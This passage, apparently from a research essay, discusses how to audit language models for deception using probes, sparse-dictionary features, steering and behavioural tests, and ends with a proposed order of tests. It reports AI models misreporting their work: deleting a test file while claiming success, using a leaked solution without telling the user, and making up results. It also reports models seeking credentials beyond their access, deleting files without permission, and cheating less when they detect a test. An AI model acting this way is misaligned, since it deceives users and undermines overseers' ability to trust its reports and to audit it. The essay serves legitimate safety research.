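It is more useful to repeat the search with several seeds on the audited model and to compare the model with its earlier versions. A direction that appears in training at the same time as the behaviour is a better candidate than one that was there all along. But Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It also had difficulty finding a clear relation between a feature's causal effect and the change in its activity. So a more active deception feature in a new version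 doesn't by itself show that the new version deceives more.

Other models are still useful for testing the search method. If the same method finds different planted traits in several models, an auditor has more reason to trust it on a new model, even if the directions all differ.

### One deception feature or many?

Deception may have no single direction. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on examples from the same dataset, the probes detected nearly every kind of deception tested, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. Their general-purpose probes did much worse. A sparse dictionary may represent this variety correctly, for example with one feature for bluffing and another for concealment. An auditor who monitors only a feature labelled "deception" would miss the others.

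Monitoring all the features creates more false alarms. With a cut-off at the 99th percentile, each feature flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts. If 20 features vary independently, about 18% of ordinary transcripts (1 − 0.99²⁰) will set off at least one alarm.

Sparsity can also favour a surface cue. "This text contains a false statement" is a simpler variable than "the model is trying to make someone believe something false", and the two coincide in many training examples. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes models in human terms, tests the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on cases where the two variables differ. In these cases, the model follows a request to be sarcastic, give only wrong answers, play a medieval peasant, or recite or translate a deceptive line. It isn't trying to deceive anyone, but the probes often had high false-alarm rates.

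The absence of a sparse feature is also weak evidence. In one transcript from Mythos Preview's training, the model deleted a test file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Text explanations of its activations mentioned a grader at about 10% of positions, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the explanations because they mentioned grading so often, and suspected that the SAE's dictionary was too small. This is plausible, but the prompt had mentioned rewards, so a tool that partly guessed from the context could have made the same mistake at many positions.

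### Reading a direction and pushing along it

A passive detector reads activations from real inputs without changing them, so a rule that interventions must stay within the activation distribution doesn't apply to it. The auditor should instead check that the examples used to set the detector's cut-off resemble the inputs it will be used on.

The rule matters for causal claims because a strong push can have a different effect from a small one. Mythos Preview once searched a computer's memory for credentials it didn't have, and a feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. When Anthropic strengthened this feature, the model refused to continue more often and so searched less. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, but then the model tried ordinary methods instead. In some other settings, a moderate push increased the bad behaviour and a stronger one led to refusal.

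Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. An auditor who tried only one strength could conclude that the feature causes the behaviour or prevents it, depending on the strength. She should test several strengths in both directions and read the resulting transcripts.

The result of an intervention is stronger evidence when the same pattern appears without the intervention. Anthropic found that adding vectors for emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. In transcripts without steering, vectors for positive emotions were also more active just before destructive actions than before harmless ones. This agreement makes it less likely that the effect is an artifact of steering.

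Anthropic also used controls, which were irrelevant directions made from pairs of sentences such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Suppressing directions for awareness of being tested produced moderately more misaligned behaviour, while the controls had smaller or insignificant effects. This is evidence that the content of the directions matters, but the test-awareness directions might still represent something closely related, such as general caution.

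### The case for behavioural evidence

An auditor can often detect a falsehood without looking at activations. In the computer-game example, the model had no way to run code, so a careful reader of the transcript could tell that it had made up the results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) at first thought some cheating alerts were grader errors. Comparing the model's statements with its code then showed that the model had misreported the numbers it used, in ways that changed what the solution did.

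Anthropic also reports behavioural tests of honesty. One, MASK, compares a model's answers under pressure with the beliefs it states without pressure. Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. In its written reasoning, it correctly identified the claims as false but treated them as low-harm. In another test, the files for a coding task contain a leaked solution, and 70.1% of the time Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user. These results don't depend on interpreting a direction, and other people can check them against the transcripts.

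The main weakness of behavioural evidence is that a model may act differently when it detects that it is being tested. In one task, peralice added a line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single artificial environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But if a model can detect an audit, its good behaviour during the audit is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

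Some falsehoods also can't be identified from the transcript. To create examples, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked a model each exam question ten times without pressure and kept only the questions for which all ten answers agreed. They then added a hint that made the model change its answer, and excluded responses that mentioned the answer key. Someone who reads only the final transcript can't tell that the model changed its answer, so a detector could add information.

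Even in this case, the correct label comes from behaviour, in the ten earlier answers. Researchers can use behavioural evidence on its own, and they need it to validate a deception direction. It therefore makes sense to rely on behaviour wherever someone can check the facts, and to use internal evidence for choosing which transcripts to read, detecting falsehoods that leave no visible sign, and estimating how much a model's awareness of being tested affects the results.

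### An order for the tests

The following order is an inference from the evidence above, not an established protocol. It starts with checks that take little effort and catch many errors. The effort estimates are rough.

1. Write down which of the four claims the audit needs, and list other variables that would fit the same labels, such as role-play, obedience or the wording of the prompt. This takes a few hours and no computing.
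2. Test the direction on cases where those variables disagree, and have a second person check the labels. Running the model is cheap, but writing and checking a few hundred good examples may take days.
3. Run a positive control by making the audited model deceive in a known way. A prompt costs almost nothing. Training a copy with a hidden trait costs much more, but it also tests for deception without an instruction.
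4. Measure false alarms on ordinary use and calculate how many alarms would be right. Most of the cost is the time people spend reviewing alarms. An auditor who only wants to choose transcripts for review can stop here.
5. Repeat the search with other seeds on the audited model, then on an earlier version and an untrained one. This is cheap for a linear probe and expensive for an SAE. Don't require agreement with other companies' models.
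6. If the claim is causal, intervene at several strengths, compare the effects with those of the whole state and of irrelevant directions, and check how far the activations move from natural ones. This takes several runs of the model for each test case.
7. Use sparsity and description length to choose between directions that have passed the earlier tests. This is cheap with an existing dictionary, but training a new one for a large model may cost more than all the other steps.

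After any further training, the auditor should repeat steps 2 to 4 on the new version, once with the old detector and once with a refitted one. If only the refitted detector works, the old one's alarms are no longer reliable.
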